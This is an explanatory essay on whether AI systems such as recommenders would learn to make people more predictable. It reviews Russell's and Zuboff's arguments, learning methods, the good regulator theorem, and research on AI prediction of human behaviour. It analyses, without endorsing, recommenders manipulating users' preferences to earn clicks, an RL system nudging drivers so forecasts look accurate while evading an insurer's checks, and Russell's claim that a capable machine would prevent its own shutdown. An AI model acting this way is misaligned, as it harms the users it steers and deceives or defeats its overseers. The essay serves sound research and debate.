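# Would a powerful AI system try to make people more predictable?

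## The claim and the ideas behind it

Many AI systems pursue goals that depend on what people do. The program that picks posts for a social media feed is scored on clicks, and an online shop's recommender on purchases. Some researchers argue that such a system can raise its score by making people more predictable, and that a far more capable system that did the same would be dangerous. The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

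In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives the example of the algorithms that choose what social media users see. He calls them not particularly intelligent, but they reach billions of people. Their designers typically set them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell writes that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. The algorithm can then show users items they will probably click on, and the platform earns more. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. On this account, the user's mind is the environment the algorithm acts on, and the algorithm learns which changes to it bring reward. Among the consequences he lists are a resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.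 Whether platforms have done any of this is contested.

An invented example shows how predictability can increase clicks. A feed shows a reader one article a day, on either football or gardening, and he will click on exactly one of the two, depending on his mood. If his mood is a coin toss that the program cannot see, no program can get a click on more than half of the days on average. If he wants football nine days in ten, a program that always shows football gets a click on 90% of days. His appetite for articles is the same in both cases, but he is easier to predict in the second, so the click rate is 40 percentage points higher.

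The same case shows that the claim is worded imprecisely. A program that maximises clicks gains nothing from a reader who never clicks, even though that reader is perfectly predictable. The program benefits from people clicking predictably, which may or may not make them more predictable in general.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses social media to warn about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down a fixed objective and build a machine to achieve it. Control engineers work this way when they minimise a cost function, and so do statisticians when they minimise prediction error. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out in 1960 that the objective had better be the one people really want. If it is wrong, and the machine is more intelligent than its makers, the machine achieves it anyway. Russell describes social media feeds as an early example, in which fairly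 stupid algorithms pursue a wrong objective on a global scale, and asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent one could do.

Russell has made the claim several times, in different words. In August 2019 he, Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg published an article in WIRED. According to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from the Berkeley research centre that Russell co-founded, the article warned of algorithms that modify preferences and feed political radicalism, and called for trials like those that drugs go through. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* returns to predictability, saying that the algorithms, in pursuit of their long-term objective, learn to manipulate people so that their clicking becomes more predictable. He kept that version in his BBC Reith Lectures, as the New Statesman (2021)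 reported, though he now said only that users with extreme preferences "seemed" to be more predictable. In the interview behind the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he instead says that a chain of content makes the user "more susceptible" to clicking on whatever comes next. He also says there that he bases the claim on mathematical models that he and his colleagues have built, because the platforms keep the relevant data to themselves.

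### Firms that sell predictions

Shoshana Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, reached a similar conclusion from economics. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* starts with Google in 2001, when investors were pressing the company for revenue after the dot-com crash. Google had been using logs of its users' searches to improve the search engine, and it began using them to match advertisements to users as well. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data beyond what a service needs to improve itself. Firms feed this surplus into machine learning to make what she calls prediction products, which are calculations of what individuals and groups will do now, soon or later, and sell them to other businesses. Zuboff (2020) names the click-through rate, the same quantity that Russell's algorithm maximises, as the first prediction product to succeed worldwide.

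In Zuboff's account, competition pushes firms to improve their predictions, because better ones sell for more. Firms first collect more data and then more kinds of data, from a person's route to work to their tone of voice. Eventually, she argues, they discover that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. To compete, she writes, firms must now "make the future for the sake of predicting it". Her examples include an engine that shuts down when the driver's insurance payment is late and the game Pokémon Go, which steered players towards restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

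The two accounts give different causes. Zuboff's is commercial: technology does what the people running the business want, and some of the engineers and data scientists she quotes say they aim to change what people do. In Russell's account, nobody at the platform needs to have that aim. Someone sets click-through as the objective, and the algorithm learns to change people's behavior as a way to achieve it.

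### Three meanings of "more predictable"

They also mean different things by prediction, and evidence for one meaning can look like evidence for another. An ordinary restaurant has examples of all the meanings that matter here.

Predictability, in the strict sense, is how little a person's behaviour varies given everything the observer knows about them. Suppose a woman used to order something different at a restaurant every week and now always has the soup. Her behaviour varies less, and any waiter can forecast it. If she instead has soup on cold days and salad on warm ones, her order still varies, but a waiter who knows the weather can predict it every time.

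The diners at another table are as changeable as ever. At six o'clock the waiter tells the kitchen that they will order the fish, and at seven he praises the fish until they do. He has made his forecast come true, and tomorrow he can do the same with the lamb. The firms Zuboff describes mostly do this. She says explicitly that they do not seek conformity to social norms. They want behaviour that reliably leads to the commercial result they have sold.

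A man who always orders what the waiter recommends is predictable to the waiter, who picks the recommendation. A stranger at the next table would find him erratic, because his orders vary as much as the recommendations do. He is easier to direct than the soup-eater, and is close to the "susceptible" user in Russell's 2022 interview. The soup-eater's order is certain, and nobody can talk her out of it.

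The word "predictable" is often used for a related idea, that people could become easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2022) describes an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A diner who develops a taste for the cheapest dish on the menu is easier to satisfy, whether or not her orders become less varied.

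Behaviour can also become more predictable without any change in what people want. Zach Freitas-Groff gives an example in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a question he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who is shown a YouTube channel that is new to them may well click on its next several videos. They have learned that the channel exists, but their tastes may be unchanged.

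### How a program learns what to show

Whether an algorithm would find its way to influencing people depends on how it learns, and two methods matter most.

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. Engineers collect, say, a million records of a feed showing somebody an article, each noting whether the person clicked. The program guesses whether each person clicked, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal settings to reduce the loss, a measure of the gap between the guesses and the records. The trained model takes in a user and an article and returns the probability of a click. Because the records describe past events, the program's guesses during training cannot change them.

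Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and it has no answer sheet. The program does something, a number comes back to show how well that went, and over many attempts the program shifts towards whatever brings higher numbers. The number is the reward. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) translates the standard vocabulary for a recommender system:

- The *state* is the current user, together with the history of that user's dealings with the system.
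- An *action* is a choice of items to recommend.
- The *reward* is the user's feedback, such as a click.
- The *transition* is the effect that the recommendation has on the state.
- A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and it is what the program learns.

The program doesn't need to be given a model of how users respond, because it can find a high-reward policy by trial and error. Russell's argument starts from the fact that the state includes the user, so effects on the state include effects on the user's habits and tastes.

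How far ahead the program counts makes a large difference. Russell's essay gives the usual target of reinforcement learning as the expected discounted sum of rewards. If *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward at the next step, and so on, the program tries to maximise

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward matters, and the program is a myopic learner, one that counts only the immediate result of each action or prediction.

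Suppose a feed can show a user familiar articles and collect 0.5 clicks a day forever, or spend one day on an unfamiliar article that earns only 0.3 clicks but starts a habit worth 0.6 clicks on every later day. A myopic learner compares 0.5 with 0.3 and stays with the familiar articles. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the familiar articles are worth 5 in total and the habit is worth 5.7, so a learner that has tried both will settle on forming the habit. The habit is worth more whenever γ is above 2/3. The reward counts only clicks, and the learner changes the user because doing so earns more of them, though nobody asked for that change. This is why *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a 2022 paper on recommenders that learn to influence their users, discusses shorter horizons as a way to make such systems more myopic.

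Russell's claim is narrower than his main text suggests. In an endnote, he concedes that a simple supervised learner may not have the effect he describes unless the company also runs A/B tests on it, giving two groups of users different versions of a product and keeping whichever scores better. A test that runs for weeks can favour a version that has changed its users in profitable ways, even if neither version was rewarded for that in training. He does expect the effect from reinforcement learning and bandit algorithms if they keep some representation of the user's state or of the user's history with the system. Bandit algorithms are simpler trial-and-error learners that track which option gives the highest reward.

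### The argument in five steps

Neither Russell nor Zuboff lays the reasoning out in stages. Without the details of any one platform, it goes like this:

1. Modelling people helps the system. Its score depends on what people do, so it does better when it can anticipate them.
2. People's variability costs the system performance. Where it cannot tell what someone will do, it has to guess or hedge, and some of the guesses are wrong.
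3. The system can affect people through what it shows, says, offers or withholds.
4. Training or planning leads the system to use that influence to make people more predictable. Training can do this by rewarding the habit, as with the feed above. A system that plans, meaning one that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts, could get there without ever having practised.
5. In a very capable system, the result is catastrophic.

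Any one of these may not hold even if the others do. A program that searches for mathematical proofs can be scored without reference to human behaviour, so modelling people may not improve its score. Other systems depend on people but perform almost as well when people's behaviour varies. A search engine, for example, can answer a query without having predicted it.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system whose outputs barely affect people will probably have no incentive to change them, whereas a system that can easily influence people often will. In their sense, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its reward, or lower its loss, during training. For example, they say a recommender could have an incentive to make its users more predictable. A system may still not learn to act on an incentive,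 because the data are too limited, the training is too short, the model lacks the capacity, or training settles on a passable policy and never finds the better one.

Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes. But he expected that, for the algorithms of 2021, noise would swamp any gain from making people more predictable. He expected the same of the simpler gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

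Russell's social media passage does not describe the catastrophe, but he has said more elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his view that people will get the objective wrong because nobody can list and correctly weigh every goal, exception and caveat. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he argued that a capable machine with a fixed objective would act in advance to stop people from switching it off. It would do this even without a survival instinct, because a machine that is off cannot achieve anything. If he is right, unpredictability about whether someone will switch the machine off would be a serious obstacle to its objective.

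Even if a system models people, does worse when their behaviour varies, can influence them and learns to narrow what they do, the harm could be minor. A music service might narrow its listeners' tastes and profit from it, but do no more harm than make their playlists tedious. To cause a catastrophe, a system would need far more reach into people's lives, and people would have to be unable to notice or undo the change.

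## How well AI systems predict what people do

The argument's premise is that a system does better when it can anticipate people. How much it could gain by making them more predictable depends on how well it already predicts them. If it can forecast nearly everything its users will do, it would gain almost nothing.

The mathematics of these systems treats people like any other part of the environment. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up as a loop between an agent and its environment. For a social media feed, the environment includes the reader. The mathematics represents his whole psychology as part of the rule that turns articles into clicks, and the program has to estimate that rule from data.

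A program that records a reader's clicks but not his moods can treat mood as a hidden variable, which it has to infer from its effects. Suppose the reader wants to read about either football or gardening each day, with equal probability. He opens the app at lunchtime on 80% of his football days and 20% of his gardening days, and otherwise opens it in the evening. If the program ignores the time, it gets a click on half of the days. If it uses the time, it can infer that he wants football at lunchtime and gardening in the evening, each with 80% probability. Its click rate then rises to 80% because it predicts the reader better, even though his behavior hasn't changed.

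*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model from Peking University. Chiron uses a language model to condense a real person's questionnaire answers, essays or online posts into a single internal representation. From this representation, Chiron estimates 109 traits and states, such as extraversion and anxiety, and predicts how the person will answer other questions.

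### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Their paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. If the title were right in general, any system that managed outcomes involving people would have to contain a model of people.

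The theorem is narrower. It measures steadiness by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, among the regulators that minimise this entropy, the simplest must be a homomorphic image of the system it regulates, which is roughly a simplified copy in which several states of the system may share one state of the regulator.

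Suppose a regulator knows the system's state exactly and picks a response to it. If one of the best regulators gives different responses in the same state, they must all lead to the same outcome, because otherwise it could make the outcome steadier by sticking to one. Switching between them is therefore needless complexity. Without it, each state has exactly one response, and "model" in the theorem means only this table of states and responses. In this sense, a waiter who brings soup on cold days and salad on warm ones has a model of the weather.

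As Virgo and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't show that every good regulator is a model, because a needlessly complex regulator can work just as well. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, and no feed has that about its readers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds that the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

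Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that doesn't require perfect knowledge. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change sensibly with each new input. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they are partly the observer's way of describing the agent. The theorem has to allow for this because researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model inside.

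Neither theorem establishes how detailed a model of people a system needs. They also don't imply that a regulator will make people steadier, because a regulator only has to keep the outcome steady. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without making the weather less changeable, and a feed that followed its readers' moods perfectly would get steady clicks even if those moods kept changing. How close real systems come to that is an empirical question.

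### Choices in psychology experiments

The best-known attempt to predict human choices across many settings is Centaur. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn from experience which one pays better. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and what the participant had done so far. They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

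Each prediction's score is its negative log-likelihood. If the model gives probability *p* to the choice that the person actually makes, the loss is −ln *p*. A confident and correct prediction has a loss near 0, and a prediction that gives two options equal probability has a loss of 0.69. Centaur's average loss was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the models that psychologists had developed for particular kinds of experiment. This means that Centaur gave the choice people made a probability of about 64% on (geometric) average, compared with about 57% for the psychologists' models. That is a clear improvement, but Centaur still failed to predict much of what people did.

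The comparison somewhat favors Centaur, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists usually fit the older models to each participant separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. When a familiar task came with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for a specialised model. With three slot machines instead of two, the losses were 0.42 and 0.98. On logical reasoning, which the training data had excluded entirely, Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92. Losses are hard to compare across tasks, since tasks with more possible answers have higher losses, but Centaur had the lower loss in all three experiments.

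Namazova and colleagues objected that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than producing a realistic series of choices. Suppose a man has played the left-hand slot machine for fifty rounds, and the machines then swap their odds. A model that always predicts he will repeat his last choice will be right on nearly every round, but it would never switch machines if it played by itself.

In one study, Centaur predicted choices better than plain Llama in a game where the odds swapped halfway through, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning model, not from people. The researchers used human data for a second game, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Centaur's own play did not show that pattern, although Binz and colleagues had reported a human-like amount of exploration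 when it played the same game. On a card-sorting test that Centaur was not trained on, a specialised model beat it both at predicting people and at behaving like them.

A program that picks the next article for someone needs to predict only their next click, and it gets feedback immediately. To plan a change in someone's habits over several months, it would have to predict a long chain of reactions, each dependent on the last, before it could observe any of them and correct its errors. Centaur's results are much better evidence that AI can predict the next choice than that it can predict such a chain. A program that learns by trial and error can avoid this problem because it doesn't need to simulate the person in advance.

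Liu and Ding (2025) also question what Centaur has learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, they took four of the tasks it did best on and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did worse than with the original text but still beat the specialised models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, which could include people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition.

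A feed could do very well with a model that predicts readers without explaining them, because only the predictions earn it clicks. But the cues such a model relies on may not carry over to new situations. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, tested language-model predictions across several behavioural studies and found that they could go badly wrong under new experimental conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship. The standard checks did not reveal the problem.

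### Predicting one particular person

Centaur learned mostly from what people in general do after a given series of choices. Its training data didn't link the same person's choices across tasks, so it had little chance to learn what is distinctive about any individual.

In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 participants each take six tasks out of a set of twelve. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's record in another, then swapped in a stranger's record for comparison. Using the right person's record instead of a stranger's cut the loss from 0.858 to 0.790, or about 8%, in tasks about risk and delay, but by less than 1% in tasks about categories and estimates. People do carry habits from one task to another, but knowing those habits improved predictions only modestly in these experiments. The model's advantage over Centaur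 also shrank on tasks it hadn't trained on.

A richer record helps more. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. In the 2026 revision of the study, the researchers gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as that person would. They held back the answers to the questions they were testing, and two weeks later they put the same questions to the participants again. For 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the results were:

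| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

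Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and politics were about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Predictions based on the interview and survey together closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again.

A good model could in principle predict people's answers with more than 79.5% accuracy, the rate at which people agree with themselves. Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of saying yes each time she hears a certain yes-or-no question. Her answers on two occasions will agree only 68% of the time, because either one may be a no while the other is a yes. But a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. People's inconsistency shows that their answers contain some noise, but their rate of agreement with themselves isn't the exact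 limit on prediction.

Other papers, including *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, often quote a figure of 85% for this work. That figure comes from the 2024 version and is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. On the same kind of ratio, the best simulation with Claude now reaches about 92%.

The simulations predicted choices in economic games much less well than survey answers. Park and colleagues put every choice, such as how much money to give to a stranger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and adding the interviews and surveys didn't help (0.29). Guessing the average choice in each game would have been off by 0.28. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21, so the simulations missed something predictable. The simulated people were also too rational, making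 choices closer to whatever earned the most money than real people did. Since the argument about steering concerns what people do, this failure matters more to it than the success with survey answers.

Similar "digital twins", simulations of particular individuals, have had mixed results. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from an existing German household survey, the kind of data a firm might already hold. Their best version answered 78.8% of held-out questions correctly for 500 people. This result isn't directly comparable with those of the American simulations, because the questions were different and may have been easier. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people's scores on one questionnaire had a correlation of a little under 0.5 with their twins' scores. When a problem called for combining several pieces of information, 99.8% of the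 twins did so, compared with 71.5% of the people.

Chiron predicts people's answers better than general-purpose models do. Across 29 kinds of questionnaire and behavioural record, it predicted 50.4% of individual answers correctly, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got between 39.3% and 41.8%. Getting half right is a better result than it may seem, because some questions had as many as ten possible answers. Chiron's estimates of people's underlying traits are still imprecise. Ye and colleagues compared the traits it inferred from people's writing with the same people's own reports and found an average correlation of 0.39, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation between people.

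### Predicting averages

Large groups are easier to predict than their members. Suppose 10,000 readers each choose independently between football and gardening every day, with equal odds. Nobody can predict what any one of them will want today, but on about 95 days in 100, between 49% and 51% of them will want football. A business that only needs the total is barely affected by how much each customer's choices vary, so it has little reason to reduce that variation. A feed is different because it has to choose an article for each reader separately.

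Much of the most impressive evidence about AI prediction concerns averages. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In such an experiment, one group might read a message about vaccines while another reads something else, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers had GPT-4, by then a rather old model, simulate respondents in each condition and compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

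GPT-4's predictions were strongly correlated with the actual results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on largely the same project, reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 could not just have remembered the results, since the correlation stayed high for studies published after its training data ended. Its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts, and Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining its predictions with the human forecasts worked better than using either alone. The correlations were lower for another 15 megastudies, which are very large studies that compare many interventions at once.

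Bickley reports that GPT-4 overstated the size of the effects by a factor of about two. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, simulations based on demographics overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the interviews and surveys only brought this down to 4.9. Part of the reason is that simulated people resemble each other too closely. Researchers usually measure an effect relative to the spread of people's answers, so if the spread is too small, the effect looks too big.

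To address the lack of variety, Ye and colleagues trained Chiron on artificial groups of respondents whose averages and spread matched published results, then tested it on real experiments that it had not seen. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 90.5% of cases, and its errors in the size of effects were at least 82% smaller than those of the general-purpose models. Training seems able to largely fix the lack of variety.

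Models are worse at predicting how responses differ between people than at predicting average effects. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, for example when a message persuades young people but puts off older ones. A system would need to predict interactions correctly to tailor its influence to different people. *The AI interviewer* also reports that the method in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) was about 78% accurate over 276 field experiments in economics.

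Accuracy also varies by country. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which reviews earlier work on opinion forecasts, reports that they tend to be most accurate for Western, English-speaking and richer countries. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, which covers 64,000 people in 64 countries, the models often got the direction of an influence right but its size wrong. For instance, they overstated the effect of education on life satisfaction, perhaps because so much writing treats education as a sign of success. For Europe, a simulation in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that used only demographics.

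### Predicting how lives turn out

The strongest evidence for a limit on prediction comes from attempts to predict people's lives years ahead. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand American children from birth. The 160 teams were given thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth birthday and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

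Even the best entries did poorly. Their R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, was about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so when one team mispredicted a child's grades, the others generally did too.

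The apparent noise that limited the teams' predictions depends on the information available, and the contest could test only the information it had. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) used a source that surveys lack: short essays that children had written at age 11 about their hopes for the future. He combined a language model's representation of each essay with genetic data and teachers' assessments. Together these explained 38% of the differences in how far the children eventually got in education. They also predicted cognitive ability with an R² of 0.7, which is close to how well a standard test predicts its own result on a second sitting. A conventional sociological model of the kind used as the contest's baseline did about as badly on Wolfram's data as it had in the contest.

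So part of what looked like noise in 2020 may have been missing information. It is unclear how much, because Wolfram predicted different outcomes from those studied in 2020. Ability and education build up over many years, while an eviction can follow from one lost job or one bad landlord, and a child's essay may contain no clue to either.

### What is left to gain by changing people

These results limit the argument, because a system can gain from making people more predictable only where it doesn't already predict them. When the feed had no information about its reader's moods, making him always want football would have raised its click rate from 50% to 100%. Once the feed can use the time of his visits, the same change adds only 20 percentage points. Better prediction is therefore a partial substitute for making people more predictable, and it is probably easier for most firms to achieve.

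Prediction errors have two sources. Some errors, such as the missed choices in the economic games, come from flaws in the model, and better models will reduce them. The rest come from noise, which no model can remove with the information it has. A system could make some of the noise predictable by gathering more data, as Wolfram did with the essays, or it could change the people. As models improve, the total gain from changing people should therefore fall, but noise will account for a growing share of the remaining errors. A very capable system that already had all the data it could get could reduce its remaining errors, however small, only by changing people.

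Models that predict people better also make it easier to influence them. Bickley recounts that Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to discourage people from getting Covid vaccines. Bickley warns that a model that refused to write such posts might still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set. With better forecasts, a system would have less to gain from changing people but more information about how to do it.

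However, a system that changes how people behave makes some of its own knowledge out of date. Its model describes how they behaved before, and models of behaviour are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Getting someone to adopt a new habit might therefore make them harder to predict at first, even if it eventually made them more predictable.

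## How influencing people lowers prediction error

Statisticians normally reduce prediction error by gathering more data or fitting a better model, and they take people's behaviour as given. A firm that can influence the people in its data can also try to reduce it by pushing their behaviour towards the forecast. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, worked out when this lowers the error and by how much. They put "improve" in inverted commas because the model itself gets no better.

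### Making forecasts come true

In their main hypothetical example, a ride-sharing or social media company wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurer, and the insurer wants to see how accurate the scores are before it pays. The two firms agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the company's app while driving. The company picks a sample of drivers for the demonstration and uses a model it has already trained to forecast how much each of them will use the app while driving seven days later. It can give the insurer these forecasts immediately.

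During the week, the company sends more notifications to drivers with high forecasts who are hardly using the app, and fewer to drivers with low forecasts who are using it a lot. A reinforcement learning program could manage this, with a reward that grows as each driver's behaviour approaches the forecast. At the end of the week, the insurer compares the forecasts with what the drivers did, finds a close match, and buys the scores.

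The insurer wanted to avoid risky drivers, but it paid a company that made some drivers more dangerous. The predictions are also worth less than the insurer thinks, because their accuracy depended on notifications that the company will probably not send to the next batch of drivers. Shmueli and Tafti argue that the insurer would struggle to find this out. If it ran an A/B test on the platform, random assignment would spread the influenced drivers evenly across both groups, and the comparison would look normal.

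Shmueli and Tafti describe similar schemes with scores for criminal behaviour and for susceptibility to Covid-19, where the company would nudge people with high scores towards crime or infection. They are explicit that they offer no new evidence of what platforms do. They also point out that nobody has to intend the harm, since a team under pressure to show good results could set such a reward carelessly. (Whether a program would find the trick when its reward is something else depends on how it learns.)

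### The error with and without influence

The mathematics starts from drivers who all look the same to the company, with the same daily distance, the same history and so on. Their behaviour *y* varies around a true average *f*. The model's forecast *f̂* depends on which data it happened to learn from. The expected squared error is

E[(*y* − *f̂*)²] = noise + bias² + model variance

- *Noise* is the variance of the drivers' behaviour around their true average.
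- *Bias* is the true average minus the average forecast, *f* − E[*f̂*], where the average runs over all the training samples the model could have had. It is positive when the forecasts are too low.
- *Model variance* is how much the forecast would differ from one training sample to another.

Now the company influences the drivers after making its forecast. Their behaviour becomes *ỹ*, which varies around a new average *f*′. The error splits into three parts:

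*ỹ* − *f̂* = (*ỹ* − *f*′) + (*f*′ − E[*f̂*]) + (E[*f̂*] − *f̂*)

These are a driver's deviation from the new average, the gap between the new average and the average forecast, and the model's deviation from its own average forecast. Squaring the sum produces the square of each part plus some cross terms. The cross terms vanish on average, because both deviations average zero and are independent of each other, and the gap is a constant. The gap itself is the average effect of the influence, *f*′ − *f*, plus the old bias, *f* − E[*f̂*]. So the expected error is now

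E[(*ỹ* − *f̂*)²] = new noise + (effect + bias)² + model variance

Suppose the drivers check the app at the wheel an average of 10 times a day and the model's average forecast is 9, so the bias is 1. If the noise is 4 (a standard deviation of two checks) and the model variance is 0.5, the error is 5.5. The company can reduce checking by one a day, an effect of −1, by sending fewer notifications.

| | Noise | (Effect + bias)² | Model variance | Expected error |
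|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, no influence | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Biased model, effect of −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Biased model, effect of −1 and half the noise | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Unbiased model, no influence | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Unbiased model, effect of −1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The push that lowers a biased model's error raises an unbiased model's error by the same amount. If the noise stays the same, a push lowers the error only if it is between zero and −2 times the bias. In this example, the push must reduce checking by less than two checks a day. A reduction of three would raise the error to 8.5.

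The company can therefore gain by pushing people towards a wrong forecast or by narrowing their behaviour, but only narrowing makes people more predictable in the strict sense. The push of −1 made up for the company's mistake and left the drivers exactly as changeable as before. A rival with an unbiased model and the same model variance would have had an error of 4.5 before the push, and would have had the same error after it once it had updated its forecast from 10 to 9. To narrow a driver's behaviour, the company might send him more notifications on days when he has hardly used the app and fewer on days when he has used it heavily, so that his use varies less from day to day. That would lower the noise for any forecaster who knew the new average.

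Shmueli and Tafti illustrate the difference with a model that fits a straight line to a curved relationship. At daily distances where the line is too high, the company can reduce its prediction error by making drivers riskier, and where it is too low, by making them safer. Where the line is right, changing the drivers' average risk adds error, so the company reduces error overall only if it also makes their behaviour vary less, by enough to outweigh what it added.

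With a flexible model and an enormous training sample, bias and model variance both become small, so narrowing is the only kind of influence that still lowers the error much. A model trained on very little data makes erratic forecasts, so the company would push drivers erratically too, and whatever it gained could be negligible compared with the model variance.

The formula somewhat understates what influence can achieve. Its derivation assumes the new average is the same whatever the trained model forecasts, but the company in the story steers drivers toward the forecasts its model actually made. If every driver did exactly what the model had forecast, the error would be zero, with no contribution from model variance. When influence follows the forecasts this closely, it is simpler to treat the trained model as fixed and count its whole distance from the truth as bias.

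### Yes-or-no behaviour

Many of the outcomes that matter, such as whether someone clicks or votes, have only two values. Shmueli and Tafti left that case for later work, and Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, took it up. If the true probability of a yes is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected squared error is

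(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The noise is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half, 0.09 when *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when the answer is certain. With app checks, the company could change the average without changing the noise, but it can't do this with yes-or-no behaviour, because the probability determines the noise. A forecaster that can change people's probabilities can therefore lower its prediction error by moving them towards 0 or 1, even if its forecasts were already correct.

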